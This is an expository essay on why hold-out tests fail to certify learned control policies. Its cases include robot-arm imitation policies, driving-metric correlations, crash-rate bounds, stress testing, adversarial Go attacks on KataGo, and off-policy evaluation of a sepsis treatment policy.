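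Cowling's study, published in October 2026, shows how a common failure can be missing from the test set. A low-cost robot arm had to pick up a green ball, rather than either of two red ones, and drop it in a basket. Cowling trained four kinds of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations. ACT predicts a sequence of actions directly, and Diffusion Policy generates one from random noise. SmolVLA and π0.5 are vision-language-action models that start from pretrained networks. Cowling compared the average action error of 82 checkpoints (saved versions of the trained models) on the 25 held-out demonstrations with their results in 930 rollouts on the real arm.

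With 200 demonstrations, the policies with lower error mostly did worse on the robot, and the rank correlation between error and performance was +0.90. A version of Diffusion Policy had the lowest error in the study but succeeded in only 3 of 110 rollouts. In 96% of its rollouts, the arm never left its rest pose.

A test set of demonstrations cannot contain this failure, because the demonstrator always started moving eventually. The closest frames are from the idle moments before the demonstrator's first movement. The correct action in those frames is to hold still, so a policy that never starts gets them right. When Cowling cut the idle moments from the training data, success rose from 2 of 40 rollouts to 34 of 70. The measured error became slightly worse, but the two versions had different test frames, so their errors are not strictly comparable.

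| Policy | Steps ahead scored | Arm never started | Correlation of error with success | Correlation expected from number of demonstrations alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 100 | 0% | −0.88 | −0.89 |
| π0.5 | 50 | 0% | −0.55 | −0.50 |
| SmolVLA | 50 | 47% | −0.68 | −0.62 |
| Diffusion Policy, idle moments cut | 24 | 9% | −0.48 | −0.48 |
| Diffusion Policy, uncut | 24 | 96% | −0.23 | −0.34 |

Within each kind of policy, models with lower error succeeded more often, but mainly because both error and success improved with more demonstrations. ACT, for instance, succeeded in 1 of 40 rollouts when trained on 12 demonstrations and in 37 of 40 when trained on 100. As the last two columns show, error predicted success no better than the number of demonstrations did. Among models trained on the same demonstrations, error did not predict success at all. Four SmolVLA models that differed only in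 random seed started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten rollouts, while their errors differed by about 1%.

The error did track how thoroughly the training data covered the board. With 12 demonstrations, the ball in a typical held-out recording was 19 mm from the nearest training position, and with 200 it was 5 mm away.

The error predicted success much better once the arm was moving. For SmolVLA, its correlation with success was −0.81 among rollouts that started, but its correlation with how often the arm started was only −0.18. At 200 demonstrations, SmolVLA and π0.5 had nearly the same error (4.98 and 5.11) and nearly the same success rate in started rollouts (71% and 73%). Their overall success rates differed much more (38% and 73%), almost entirely because SmolVLA often failed to start.

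Cowling could fairly compare errors only between these two policies, because both errors are measured over the next 50 steps. ACT's error is measured over 100 steps and Diffusion Policy's over 24. Errors grow the further ahead a policy predicts, so ACT's would be higher even if its predictions were equally good. The different horizons probably explain part of the reversed ranking, but not why a policy with such a low error hardly ever moved. The study also covers one task on one arm, and most checkpoints had only ten rollouts, so their success rates are uncertain by about 15 percentage points.

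Cowling measured success at a task rather than safety, which is a bigger limitation for certification. An arm that stays at rest does not hit anyone, so the policy with 3 successes might easily satisfy a requirement to avoid collisions. The study therefore does not show that low error is associated with danger. But the reason the test missed the failure also applies to safety. Demonstrations leave out the states that competent people avoid, and in many of those states something is about to go wrong. Standing still can also be dangerous in other settings. Cowling compares the arm to driving policies that stop and then do not start moving again, because in their training data a stopped car usually stays stopped.

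To detect this failure, Cowling proposes showing each policy the opening frames of a demonstration and checking whether its predicted actions would move the arm within a second. This test might well work, but Cowling knew to propose it only after watching the robot fail.

### Sixty-seven other measures

Developers also have to choose which error to measure. A diffusion policy's loss measures how well the network removes noise added to a demonstrated action, across all noise levels, and only indirectly measures the actions the policy produces. After long training, the network pulls noisy inputs strongly towards actions in its training data. These usually don't include the right action for a new frame, so the average loss on new frames rises, even though the full denoising process produces actions that suit those frames increasingly well.

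In Cowling's study, the held-out loss of Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA rose two- to five-fold during training, while the error in their actions stayed level or fell by up to 29%. Stopping at the lowest held-out loss would have ended every run a tenth of the way through.

Abbas, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity*, searched much more widely for a measure that predicts success. They trained 281 policies from seven families to grasp a network cable's connector with a five-fingered hand and plug it into a socket, and ran about 1,700 trials on the real robot. For the policies they tried on the robot, they calculated 67 measures from held-out recordings. About three of the 67 would pass the usual 5% significance threshold by chance, so they corrected for this and also required each correlation to keep its sign when they left out any single policy.

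Only five measures passed, and only for the insertion skill in one family of policies, with 21 checkpoints. Their correlations with success were between −0.70 and −0.80. All five describe how short, direct and smooth the predicted path is, and are so similar that they amount to a single measure. Policies with jittery predictions tended to hover at the socket. Validation loss was almost uncorrelated with success (+0.08) across the same 21 checkpoints.

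None of the 67 measures predicted whether the hand would pick up the connector. Abbas and colleagues suggest that grasps fail at first contact, which a replayed recording doesn't reproduce. This would also be a serious problem for safety testing, since many injuries begin with contact.

### From a four-second plan to a whole drive

The remaining premise is that a policy's error on single steps predicts how a whole run turns out. This fails in the worst case, where the total loss from an error rate ε can grow as εT² over T decisions, but real systems may behave better. Driving researchers have checked the premise by comparing scores from open-loop evaluation, which scores a policy's outputs on recorded states without letting them take effect, with scores from closed-loop evaluation, which lets the policy drive, usually in a simulator.

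The best evidence for the premise comes from Waymo. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Waymo team found a power law relating open-loop loss to closed-loop failure rates as a single family of models receives more data and computing power. A developer scaling up one design therefore has some reason to trust the loss, but the relationship does not hold between different designs.

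Wang and colleagues used published results to compare different designs. Across seven systems, the distance between the planned and recorded paths had a rank correlation of only −0.36 with the closed-loop driving score, which could easily have arisen by chance. The system with the smallest distance had the second-worst driving score.

A more elaborate open-loop test, NAVSIM, did much better. It takes the system's plan for the next four seconds, simulates the car following it among the recorded traffic, and scores the result on collisions, staying on the drivable area, time to collision, comfort and progress. For eight systems, the overall NAVSIM score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with driving scores on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in CARLA. Higher is better for both scores, so a positive correlation means the two tests tend to agree on which systems are better. With only eight systems,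 a rough 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.5 to 0.98.

The individual parts of the NAVSIM score are less encouraging for safety. Progress along the route had a correlation of 0.83 with the driving score, but avoiding collisions had a correlation of only 0.45. One reason is that all eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100 on avoiding collisions, so they barely differed. The rough interval around 0.45 runs from −0.4 to 0.9, so the true correlation is very uncertain. The driving score also depends heavily on finishing the route, so it is not a crash rate.

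SafeDrive had the best scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable area and time to collision, but it ranked only fifth of eight systems in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly. That explanation is doubtful because, as they describe it, the scoring protocol they used for these systems reports slow driving separately and relaxes the time limit.

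They also describe two ways a good four-second plan can lead to a bad drive. Recorded traffic does not react, so cutting closely in front of another car can look safe when that car continues along its recorded path. In closed loop, its driver may brake or swerve. Small tendencies can also add up. A car that drives slightly too slowly loses almost nothing in four seconds, but on a longer route it may miss a green light and fall further behind.

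*BridgeSim* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how run length affects the comparison. Driving policies that plan about four seconds ahead were run in simulation for 4, 8, 12 and 16 seconds, all much shorter than an ordinary trip. Open-loop scores had some predictive value for the four-second runs, but the correlation fell sharply when the run was longer than the plan.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the simulator's unfamiliar images caused the gap between open-loop and closed-loop results. Adding a network that converts between the two kinds of image data restored much of the policies' accuracy, but most of the gap remained. They attribute it mainly to training that rewards a good complete plan, whereas a car in operation carries out the first part of each plan and then makes a new one.

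DiffusionDriveV2, one of the policies in their tests, refines the earlier DiffusionDrive and has better open-loop scores. In simulated traffic that reacts to the car, however, its driving score was 32, compared with 45 for DiffusionDrive. Most of the difference came from completing less of the route (46% against 60%), and the collision scores were nearly equal (94.6 and 95.4). As with the robot arm, the open-loop score did not predict performance, but this is only weak evidence about crashes.

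### What the test is good for

Hold-out error is useful during development. Cowling recommends using the error in a policy's actions to decide when to stop training, and to catch broken training runs or mistakes in the list of recordings. Huang and colleagues' measure is useful for choosing among close variants of a policy. In simulation, it picked the best policy in each of six groups whose members differed in one respect, such as the amount of data or the size of a component. Cowling, Huang and colleagues, and Abbas and colleagues conclude that such measures cannot replace trials on the robot.

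Choosing the better policy is also much easier than certifying that a policy is safe. A correlation between hold-out scores and performance in use measures how well the scores rank a group of policies, so it could be perfect even if every policy in the group crashed once a day.

For safety, a hold-out test is most useful on a single component whose outputs have little effect on its next inputs. With enough independent and representative samples, the pedestrian detector's developers can claim with 95% confidence that it misses less than 3.4% of pedestrians in conditions like those they sampled. Engineers can use this figure in a larger argument about what the car does after a miss. A bad result can be useful by itself. If the detector misses a fifth of the pedestrians in dark clothing, its developers have good reason to fix it before anyone relies on it at night.

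Hoeffding's inequality can also apply to safety directly if each sample is a complete rollout and the loss is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. The average loss is then the probability of a crash, so we don't need to assume that average error tracks harm or that errors on single steps predict the outcomes of whole runs. But the rollouts must still resemble real use, and there must be enough of them to measure a rare event.

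## Counting rare failures and searching for them

Measuring a crash rate from complete rollouts is difficult mainly because it takes many runs. Dangerous failures are rare in any policy anyone would seriously consider using, so a short test will usually contain none, whether or not the policy is good enough.

### The rule of three

Suppose every run fails with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance of no failure in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

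(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if n independent runs produce no failures, the failure probability is below 3/n with 95% confidence, so 10,000 runs without a crash put the crash probability below 0.03%. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 1.4% for the same runs, because it has to hold for every loss between 0 and 1, including losses that vary far more than a crash count near zero. The 3 becomes 4.7 after one failure, 6.3 after two and 7.8 after three.

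If its assumptions hold, this is a probabilistic certificate. For a warehouse robot whose worst failure is a dropped box, 10,000 runs may be enough evidence.

The tolerable failure rate is much lower for life-critical systems, where a common target is one failure in 10⁹ hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate takes 3 billion failure-free hours, which is about 340,000 years for one system or 340 years for a thousand copies running in parallel.

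### How far driverless cars have come

Cars have an easier target, because human drivers are not nearly that reliable. Kalra and Paddock's RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety* (2016) starts from the US rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

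It is harder to show that the cars are safer than people. If they really are 20% safer, a test needs 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing it. The report's often-quoted figure of 5 billion miles gives only an even chance. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates like these rely on the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. That matters little here, because the 275 million figure does not use that distribution, and a fleet driving 5 billion miles at the assumed rate would have about 43 deaths, which is enough for the approximation to work.

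The assumption about fleet size is much more outdated. When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test fleet had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, which grew out of that project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. This is close to 275 million, but it does not settle the question about deaths, because the 275 million miles must be free of deaths and Waymo's published totals combine deaths with serious injuries. Waymo also says it has too few miles for a statistical comparison of fatal crashes.

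The evidence on serious injuries is now strong. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a difference of 55 crashes. This implies about 3 crashes, compared with 58 for human drivers. The upper bound for a count of three is 7.8, which is still 87% below the human figure, if that figure is accurate. A peer-reviewed 2025 paper applied the same method to Waymo's first 56.7 million miles.

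Independent researchers have reached a similar conclusion about crashes in general. In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the written account of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% below the rate of 4.06 for human drivers.

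None of those crashes was fatal. By the rule of three, no fatal crashes in 50 million miles gives an upper bound of 6 per 100 million miles. Human drivers in the comparison were involved in about 2.2. The record is therefore compatible with a car nearly three times as deadly as a human driver, and a car exactly as deadly would have had a one-in-three chance of the same record.

Some of the advantage over human drivers also has little to do with driving skill. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so fewer people were there to be hurt. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Teoh and colleagues warn that beating it does not by itself make a deployment "safe". Waymo also collected most of this evidence from its passenger service, so the evidence could not have been used to certify the cars before that service began.

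### What has to stay the same

The rule of three assumes independent runs, but cars with the same software can fail together, as when two Waymo cars hit the same towed pickup. It also assumes that the policy tested is the one in use, and Waymo's 271.3 million miles combine every software release to date. Suppose a fleet drives 20 million miles a month and gets new software every month. A month without deaths would give an upper bound of 15 deaths per 100 million miles for that release, about seven times the human rate in Teoh and colleagues' comparison.

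Pooling test results across releases is reasonable if each release is at least as safe as the last, but that is what a new test should establish. Discarding all earlier evidence after every small update would also be unreasonable. But retraining a network is more worrying than correcting one line of code, because it can alter the policy's action in any state.

The conditions must also stay the same. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in cities without appreciable snow, so it provides very little evidence about safety on a motorway in a blizzard. Another 100 million miles in Phoenix would not provide that evidence.

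A company can simulate as many miles as its computing budget allows without changing the software, but the resulting bound on crash probability applies to the simulated world. If a simulator leaves out a situation that occurs on one trip in a million, and the policy always crashes in it, the real crash probability is at least one in a million per trip, however many simulated trips are run. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own software in their place. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about how the software performs in situations where people make mistakes, but a collection of human crashes is unlikely to include errors that people rarely make, such as pulling over with a pedestrian underneath the car.

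The calculation is useful even though its premises never hold exactly. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a system-safety mailing list, points out that a claim is certainly overoptimistic if the evidence for it would be insufficient even with nothing changed and every mile relevant.

### Why cleverer statistics do not reach a billion hours

This problem predates learned policies. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered flight-control software with a permitted failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission. Software at that limit would fail on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, so waiting for one failure would take over a million years. Butler and Finelli then examined two ways engineers had hoped to shorten the test.

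One approach was to extrapolate from debugging. In one cited experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six rounds of repair. Extending a line through these figures suggests that the program would reach the target after 23 repairs. But the later bugs appear so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second.

The other was to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority answer. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, at least two fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. That estimate depends on independence, but when the researchers Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, they found far more shared failures than independence would predict.

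A long test can miss joint failures. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably include no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed that the versions fail independently would calculate a failure rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, when the true rate is over 300 times higher. Ruling out joint failures takes as long as testing the whole system directly. There is even more reason to expect them from networks trained on the same data than from programs written by separate teams.

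Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs infrequently but can be tested quickly, though this would not cover a car that makes ten decisions a second. If the software received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected test time would fall to 1.3 years.

Littlewood and Strigini made a related argument the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Suppose a system has run for t hours without failing, and nobody had any reason beforehand to favour one failure rate λ over another. The updated belief about λ then has density t·e^(−λt), and the chance of surviving another t hours is

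∫ t·e^(−λt) · e^(−λt) dλ = 1/2

So 10,000 hours without a failure justify only even odds of another 10,000. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the reliability levels that can be scientifically justified "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at its strictest level, even though it recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

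### Counting what was known before the test

However, developers don't start from ignorance, because they design, inspect and simulate a car before it goes on the road. According to the mailing-list message, the realistic question is how much the driving adds to the confidence they already have.

Suppose the earlier evidence justifies 90% confidence that a car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The cautious choice is to put the remaining 10% on a rate just above the human one, where a bad car is hardest to detect. The odds that the car is good then start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence. After n miles without a death, the odds have grown by a factor of exp(n × 0.98 × 10⁻⁸). They need to grow by a factor of 19/9, which takes about 76 million miles instead of 275 million.

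This large reduction in test miles is valid only if the 90% is justified. Starting with 50% confidence, the same calculation requires 300 million miles, which eliminates the reduction. Prior confidence also doesn't make the billion-hour target practical to test. Starting with 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, it would still take 830 million failure-free hours, or about 95,000 years, to be 95% confident that the rate is below 10⁻⁹, so nearly all of the confidence has to come from something other than the test.

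### Making failures more common

Testers need fewer simulation runs if they concentrate on dangerous situations. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van on one trip in 10,000, and the policy hits her in one of every 1,000 such encounters. The probability of such a crash is then 10⁻⁷ per trip, and collecting 100 crashes by random simulation would take about a billion trips. If every simulated trip includes such a pedestrian, it takes about 100,000. The tester then multiplies the measured crash rate by 1/10,000 to get the rate per ordinary trip.

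This method is called importance sampling. Let x be everything that happens to the car during a run, p(x) its probability in real traffic, and q(x) its probability in the test. Each failed run counts as p(x)/q(x) failures instead of one, and this count, averaged over all runs, estimates the probability of failure in real traffic.

The estimate is correct on average only if q gives some chance to every failure that can happen under p. Suppose the policy also crashes in heavy smoke, on three trips in 10 million, and the test never includes smoke. The estimate will be about 10⁻⁷ when the truth is 4 × 10⁻⁷, and running more tests will shrink the margin of error without correcting the estimate. The weights also depend on knowledge from outside the test. If they assume that pedestrians step out on one trip in 10,000 and the true rate is one in 1,000, the estimate of that risk is ten times too low.

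Adaptive stress testing, which researchers first developed for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, searches for failures instead of estimating how often they happen. A second learning agent controls the disturbances in a simulator. It receives a reward for causing a failure or, until it finds one, for getting close. Each disturbance lowers its score, and less probable disturbances lower it more. The highest-scoring run is therefore the most likely way for the policy to fail.

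The toy car, for example, might be travelling at 20 m/s, 31 m from its obstacle, with a cautious policy that brakes whenever the predicted gap is 32 m or less. The prediction errors are independent from step to step, with a standard deviation of 1 m. The car reaches an unsafe state only if it coasts at 31, 29 and 27 m, which requires errors above 1, 3 and 5 m in turn. This happens in about one run in 16 billion. Random simulation would almost certainly miss it, whereas a stress test would steer its search towards errors just above those three values.

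Such an example can be useful even if the failure is too unlikely to matter. An engineer who sees three growing overestimates in a row may ask whether a real sensor's errors are independent. If a single error persists throughout the run, one overestimate of more than 5 m is enough to cause the failure. For the same policy and the same average error, the probability of failure is then about one in 3.5 million, roughly 4,700 times as high as with independent errors.

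### Testing a policy where its choice matters

Methods designed for learned policies often look for states in which a wrong action is fatal but a right one is still available. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler, Cano and colleagues, 2022) finds such states in Super Mario Bros. with a simple search that plays forward and returns to an earlier state whenever Mario dies. Those earlier states mark the boundary of safety once the search has completed the level. The testers then start the trained policy in or near those states and count how often it dies.

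Because an action can have several outcomes, the search has to repeat it. If the rarest outcome has a 10% chance, the search needs 22 tries for a 90% chance of seeing it, by the same calculation as the rule of three. The method's boundary states all lie along one successful route through the level, so a policy that takes another route may meet dangers that the search never found.

Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024), in *Test Where Decisions Matter*, go further and obtain a proof, provided that they have a complete model of the environment with a finite number of states. Their method works as follows:

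1. For every state, calculate the chance of staying safe if all untested decisions are as good as possible, and again if they are as bad as possible.
2. Rank the states by how much the choice of action changes the optimistic figure.
3. Ask the policy what it would do in the top-ranked states, and fix those answers in the model.
4. Repeat until the two figures agree closely enough or the testing budget runs out.

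For the toy car, the choice at 60 m doesn't affect this figure, because the car can still brake later. At 27 m and 20 m/s the choice determines the figure, so the method tests that state early. With predictor B, the policy coasts there. The state at 27 m then counts as unsafe for this policy, which makes the decision at 29 m critical, and the unsafe region grows backward until it includes every state from which the policy crashes. If the policy brakes instead, the pessimistic figure rises. Once it is high enough, the policy is provably safe from that state, even without tests of all its other decisions.

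This method queries the policy less often, but its calculation still runs over every state in the model, so it would not work on the 10²⁰ states of the ten-variable braking problem. For larger models, Pranger and colleagues group similar states and test only some from each group, but they acknowledge that this can miss unsafe behaviour. For example, if a group is "obstacle ahead", the tests could easily miss an error that occurs only at gaps of 20 to 30 m.

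*Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration* (Le, Shefin and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to search for safety violations without a complete model. The method summarises recorded runs as a small graph and checks the graph for paths to unsafe states. If it finds none, it runs the policy from the riskiest recorded states and steers it towards situations that the recordings cover poorly. In two simulated control tasks and one insulin-dosing task, it found significantly more violations than the search methods it was compared with.

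Le and colleagues' algorithm records a violation when a learned risk estimate passes a threshold, so it can raise false alarms and miss real dangers wherever that estimate is wrong. Their guarantee about undetected violations also has a gap. It assumes that the graph includes everything the policy can reach, but they search beyond the graph because it may leave out critical transitions.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

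The board game Go provides an example of what such a search can find in a policy that performs very well on average. KataGo, a freely available Go program, learned mainly by playing millions of games against itself and is far stronger than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) trained an opponent solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

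Human amateurs easily beat the adversary, so its wins against KataGo did not come from playing Go well. It mainly wins by letting KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounding the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned this strategy and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help. The attack also worked against other leading programs that the adversary had not trained against.

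Suppose KataGo had first won 1,000 games in a row against professionals. The rule of three would put its chance of losing to such an opponent below 0.3%, and that would be correct. Professionals don't play in the way that leads to these positions, and neither did KataGo in its games against itself. The losing positions existed, but ordinary play hardly ever reached them, even though Go has fixed rules and can be simulated perfectly.

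Knowing about the weakness has not made it easy to remove. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, tested three defences by training new attackers against each:

| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training on positions built to show the attack | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of training attacker and defender against each other | 81% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

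Some of the defences stopped the original attack, so a developer who retested only against the old opponent could have declared the problem solved. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the same ring of stones. The programs had evidently not learned the general rule for when such a ring is in danger from patches for the known examples.

Other drivers seldom look for ways to make a driverless car crash, and a dangerous state that almost never arises adds little to the accident rate. The 97% loss rate in Go therefore doesn't imply a similar failure rate on the road. The Go result matters more when someone has a reason to attack the policy, and for testing claims that no permitted disturbance can cause a failure.

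### When the search finds nothing

A directed search that finds no failures is hard to interpret. If 10,000 runs sampled at random from the conditions of use contain no crash, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the crash rate. A directed search that finds no crash in 10,000 runs gives no such bound, because its runs were not sampled from those conditions and may all lie in one small part of the state space. Pranger and colleagues make this criticism of earlier search methods, which expose failures well but do not properly measure what they have covered.

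A search that finds no failures is some evidence that a policy is safe if the same search reliably finds failures in comparable policies. A tester can plant known faults and measure how many the search detects. But this only measures how well the search finds faults that someone thought to plant, and few people would have thought of the ring before 2023.

A search that finds no failures proves a policy safe only if there is a reason why the untested states are safe too. For the handwritten policy that brakes fully below 30 m, one calculation at the highest permitted speed is enough. At 20 m/s the car may coast from 30 m to 28 m before it brakes, and it then stops with 3 m to spare. Stopping distance and the distance covered between decisions both shrink at lower speeds, so every slower approach is also safe. There is no such argument for the policy that uses predictor B. It correctly brakes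 at a true gap of 15 m and coasts at 35 m, but these two results don't show what it does at 27 m.

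## Judging a treatment policy from past patients' records

Counting crashes and searching for failures both involve running the policy, on a road or in a simulator. Hospitals usually can't do this with a new treatment policy. Doctors can't ethically try it on patients without some evidence that it may be better than current care, and for many illnesses no simulator predicts patients' responses well enough to provide that evidence. Developers therefore rely on held-out records of patients whom other people treated.

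A predictor is easy to test on past patients' records, because each record contains the outcome it should have predicted. But when a treatment policy recommends a different dose from the one the patient received, the record doesn't show what the recommended dose would have done.

### The AI Clinician

The best-known example concerns sepsis, in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. Intensive care doctors often give these patients fluids through a vein and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Practice varies widely, and nobody knows the best doses. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), trained a policy to choose them:

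1. They divided the records of 17,083 admissions at a Boston hospital into four-hour steps, each with 48 variables such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results.
2. A clustering algorithm sorted the steps into 750 groups with similar values, and each group became a state.
3. Five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor gave 25 possible actions.
4. Using 80% of the admissions, they counted how often each action led from one state to another.
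5. They set a reward of 100 for survival and −100 for death, then calculated the action with the highest expected reward in every state.

The researchers left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times, a simple form of pessimism about unfamiliar actions. They built 500 versions with different groupings, picked one using the remaining 20% of admissions, and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive care units. Testing the chosen version on new data was good practice because the best of 500 estimates is likely to be too high by chance.

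In the new data, the AI Clinician's policy had an estimated value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. Mortality was also lowest among patients who received doses close to those the policy recommended.

These values can be converted into mortality rates. The calculation discounts the final reward by 1% per step, so for a typical stay of 14 steps, 56.9 corresponds to a mortality of about 18%, close to the 16% of patients who actually died in hospital. A value of 84.5 corresponds to about 2%. Better doses of two drugs are very unlikely to prevent almost nine in ten deaths, so the estimate of 84.5 needs examining.

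### Ten patients out of ten thousand

Estimating the value of one policy from data that another policy produced is called off-policy evaluation. A common method is importance weighting, the same idea that lets a tester correct for simulating too many dangerous situations. Each patient's outcome counts more if the new policy would have been likely to choose the same treatments, and less if it would not:

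estimated value = (1/N) × Σ wₙRₙ

wₙ = product over all decisions t of [ π_new(aₜ|sₜ) / π_old(aₜ|sₜ) ]

Here N is the number of patients and Rₙ is the final reward for patient n. The term π_new(aₜ|sₜ) is the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded action in the recorded state, and π_old(aₜ|sₜ) is the probability that the doctors would. With enough records and a complete description of each state, the estimate is correct on average.

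Suppose the new policy recommends a single action at each of ten decisions, and doctors choose that action half the time. A patient whose treatment differs from the policy's recommendation even once gets a weight of zero. The chance that all ten decisions match is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000, so 10,000 records leave about ten patients, each with a weight of 1,024. If all ten survived, the 95% upper bound on mortality would still be 26%. With 20 decisions, we would need about a million records to expect one match.

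In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) found the same problem in real sepsis records. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had a non-zero weight under a learned policy. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action matched the treatment of only 167 patients from start to finish. Three of the AI Clinician's developers worked on this paper, which came out several months before the AI Clinician paper.

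The 25 patients who match also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour steps compared with 13 for all patients. Under one weighting method, the highest-scoring policy was never to give either treatment. Only patients who had received neither matched that policy, and doctors had mostly left them untreated because they were less ill.

Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of N makes the estimate more stable by preventing implausibly large values, but it introduces some bias. Komorowski and colleagues did this and also treated the AI Clinician as if it took its recommended action 99% of the time and chose another action otherwise, so that no patient's weight was exactly zero. However, in the ten-decision example, patients whose treatment matched the recommendations throughout would still carry about 90% of the total weight on average (0.99¹⁰), so the estimate would depend mainly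 on about ten people.

### A dispute about doing nothing

The AI Clinician's own results gave a similar reason for caution, because a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions. In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) argued that a policy could score well by disagreeing with doctors in difficult cases. When a very sick patient dies despite good care, the death lowers the doctors' score but barely affects the score of a policy that would have treated the patient differently.

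They also objected to the four-hour steps. Within one step, a patient's blood pressure can drop sharply and then recover once a vasopressor is given. The summary of that step may then show normal blood pressure together with a vasopressor, and a policy could learn from this to give the drug to people who don't need it. When Jeter and colleagues built their own version of the system, it recommended no treatment for one patient during several hours of dangerously low blood pressure.

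Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the system was a proof of concept and nowhere near ready to direct treatment. They pointed out that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both drugs. The objection is fair, and one patient's chart can't establish how the original policy behaves. Komorowski and colleagues agreed that four-hour intervals were coarse. They defended rewarding only survival, because treatments that improve blood pressure in the short term can reduce long-term survival.

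Their answer about the no-drug policy is weaker. They explained that its score came only from the healthiest patients, and argued that the AI Clinician could not have the same bias because it recommended more vasopressors than doctors gave. The two policies do differ, but the weighting can still favour healthier patients under both.

They also reported that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the recorded decisions matched the recommended action. This gives some protection against bizarre treatments but is much less reassuring about the evaluation. If doctors agreed with the policy only 5% of the time, one patient in 400 would match it for two decisions in a row.

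### Sicker patients get more treatment

A larger number of matching patients would not solve the other main problem, confounding. A confounder is something that affects both the treatment and the outcome, such as how ill the patient is. Suppose a drug prevents a fifth of deaths among both mildly and severely ill patients, and doctors give it to 20% of the mildly ill and 80% of the severely ill:

| | Treated | Untreated |
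|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 8 of 100 die | 40 of 400 die |
| Severely ill | 160 of 400 die | 50 of 100 die |
| All patients | 168 of 500 die (34%) | 90 of 500 die (18%) |

The drug helps both groups, yet treated patients die almost twice as often overall. If the records include severity, an analyst can compare patients within each row and find the benefit. If they don't, the drug looks harmful, and ten million more records of the same kind would only make the wrong estimate more precise.

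Importance weighting has the same weakness. To estimate mortality if everyone received the drug, the analyst weights each treated patient by 1 divided by the probability that doctors would give that patient the drug. Without severity in the records, that probability appears to be 50% for every patient, so each treated patient gets a weight of 2 and the estimate is 34%. The correct weights are 5 for mildly ill patients and 1.25 for severely ill ones, which give the true figure of 24%.

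A hold-out test would not reveal this mistake. Its guarantee covers average error on cases like the recorded ones, where doctors also treated sicker patients more heavily. Records from another hospital would probably have the same flaw.

Gottesman and colleagues found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the most severely ill patients. Doctors nearly always treat such patients aggressively, and many die anyway. Because there were almost no records of severely ill patients who went untreated, the algorithm estimated that minimal treatment might be better.

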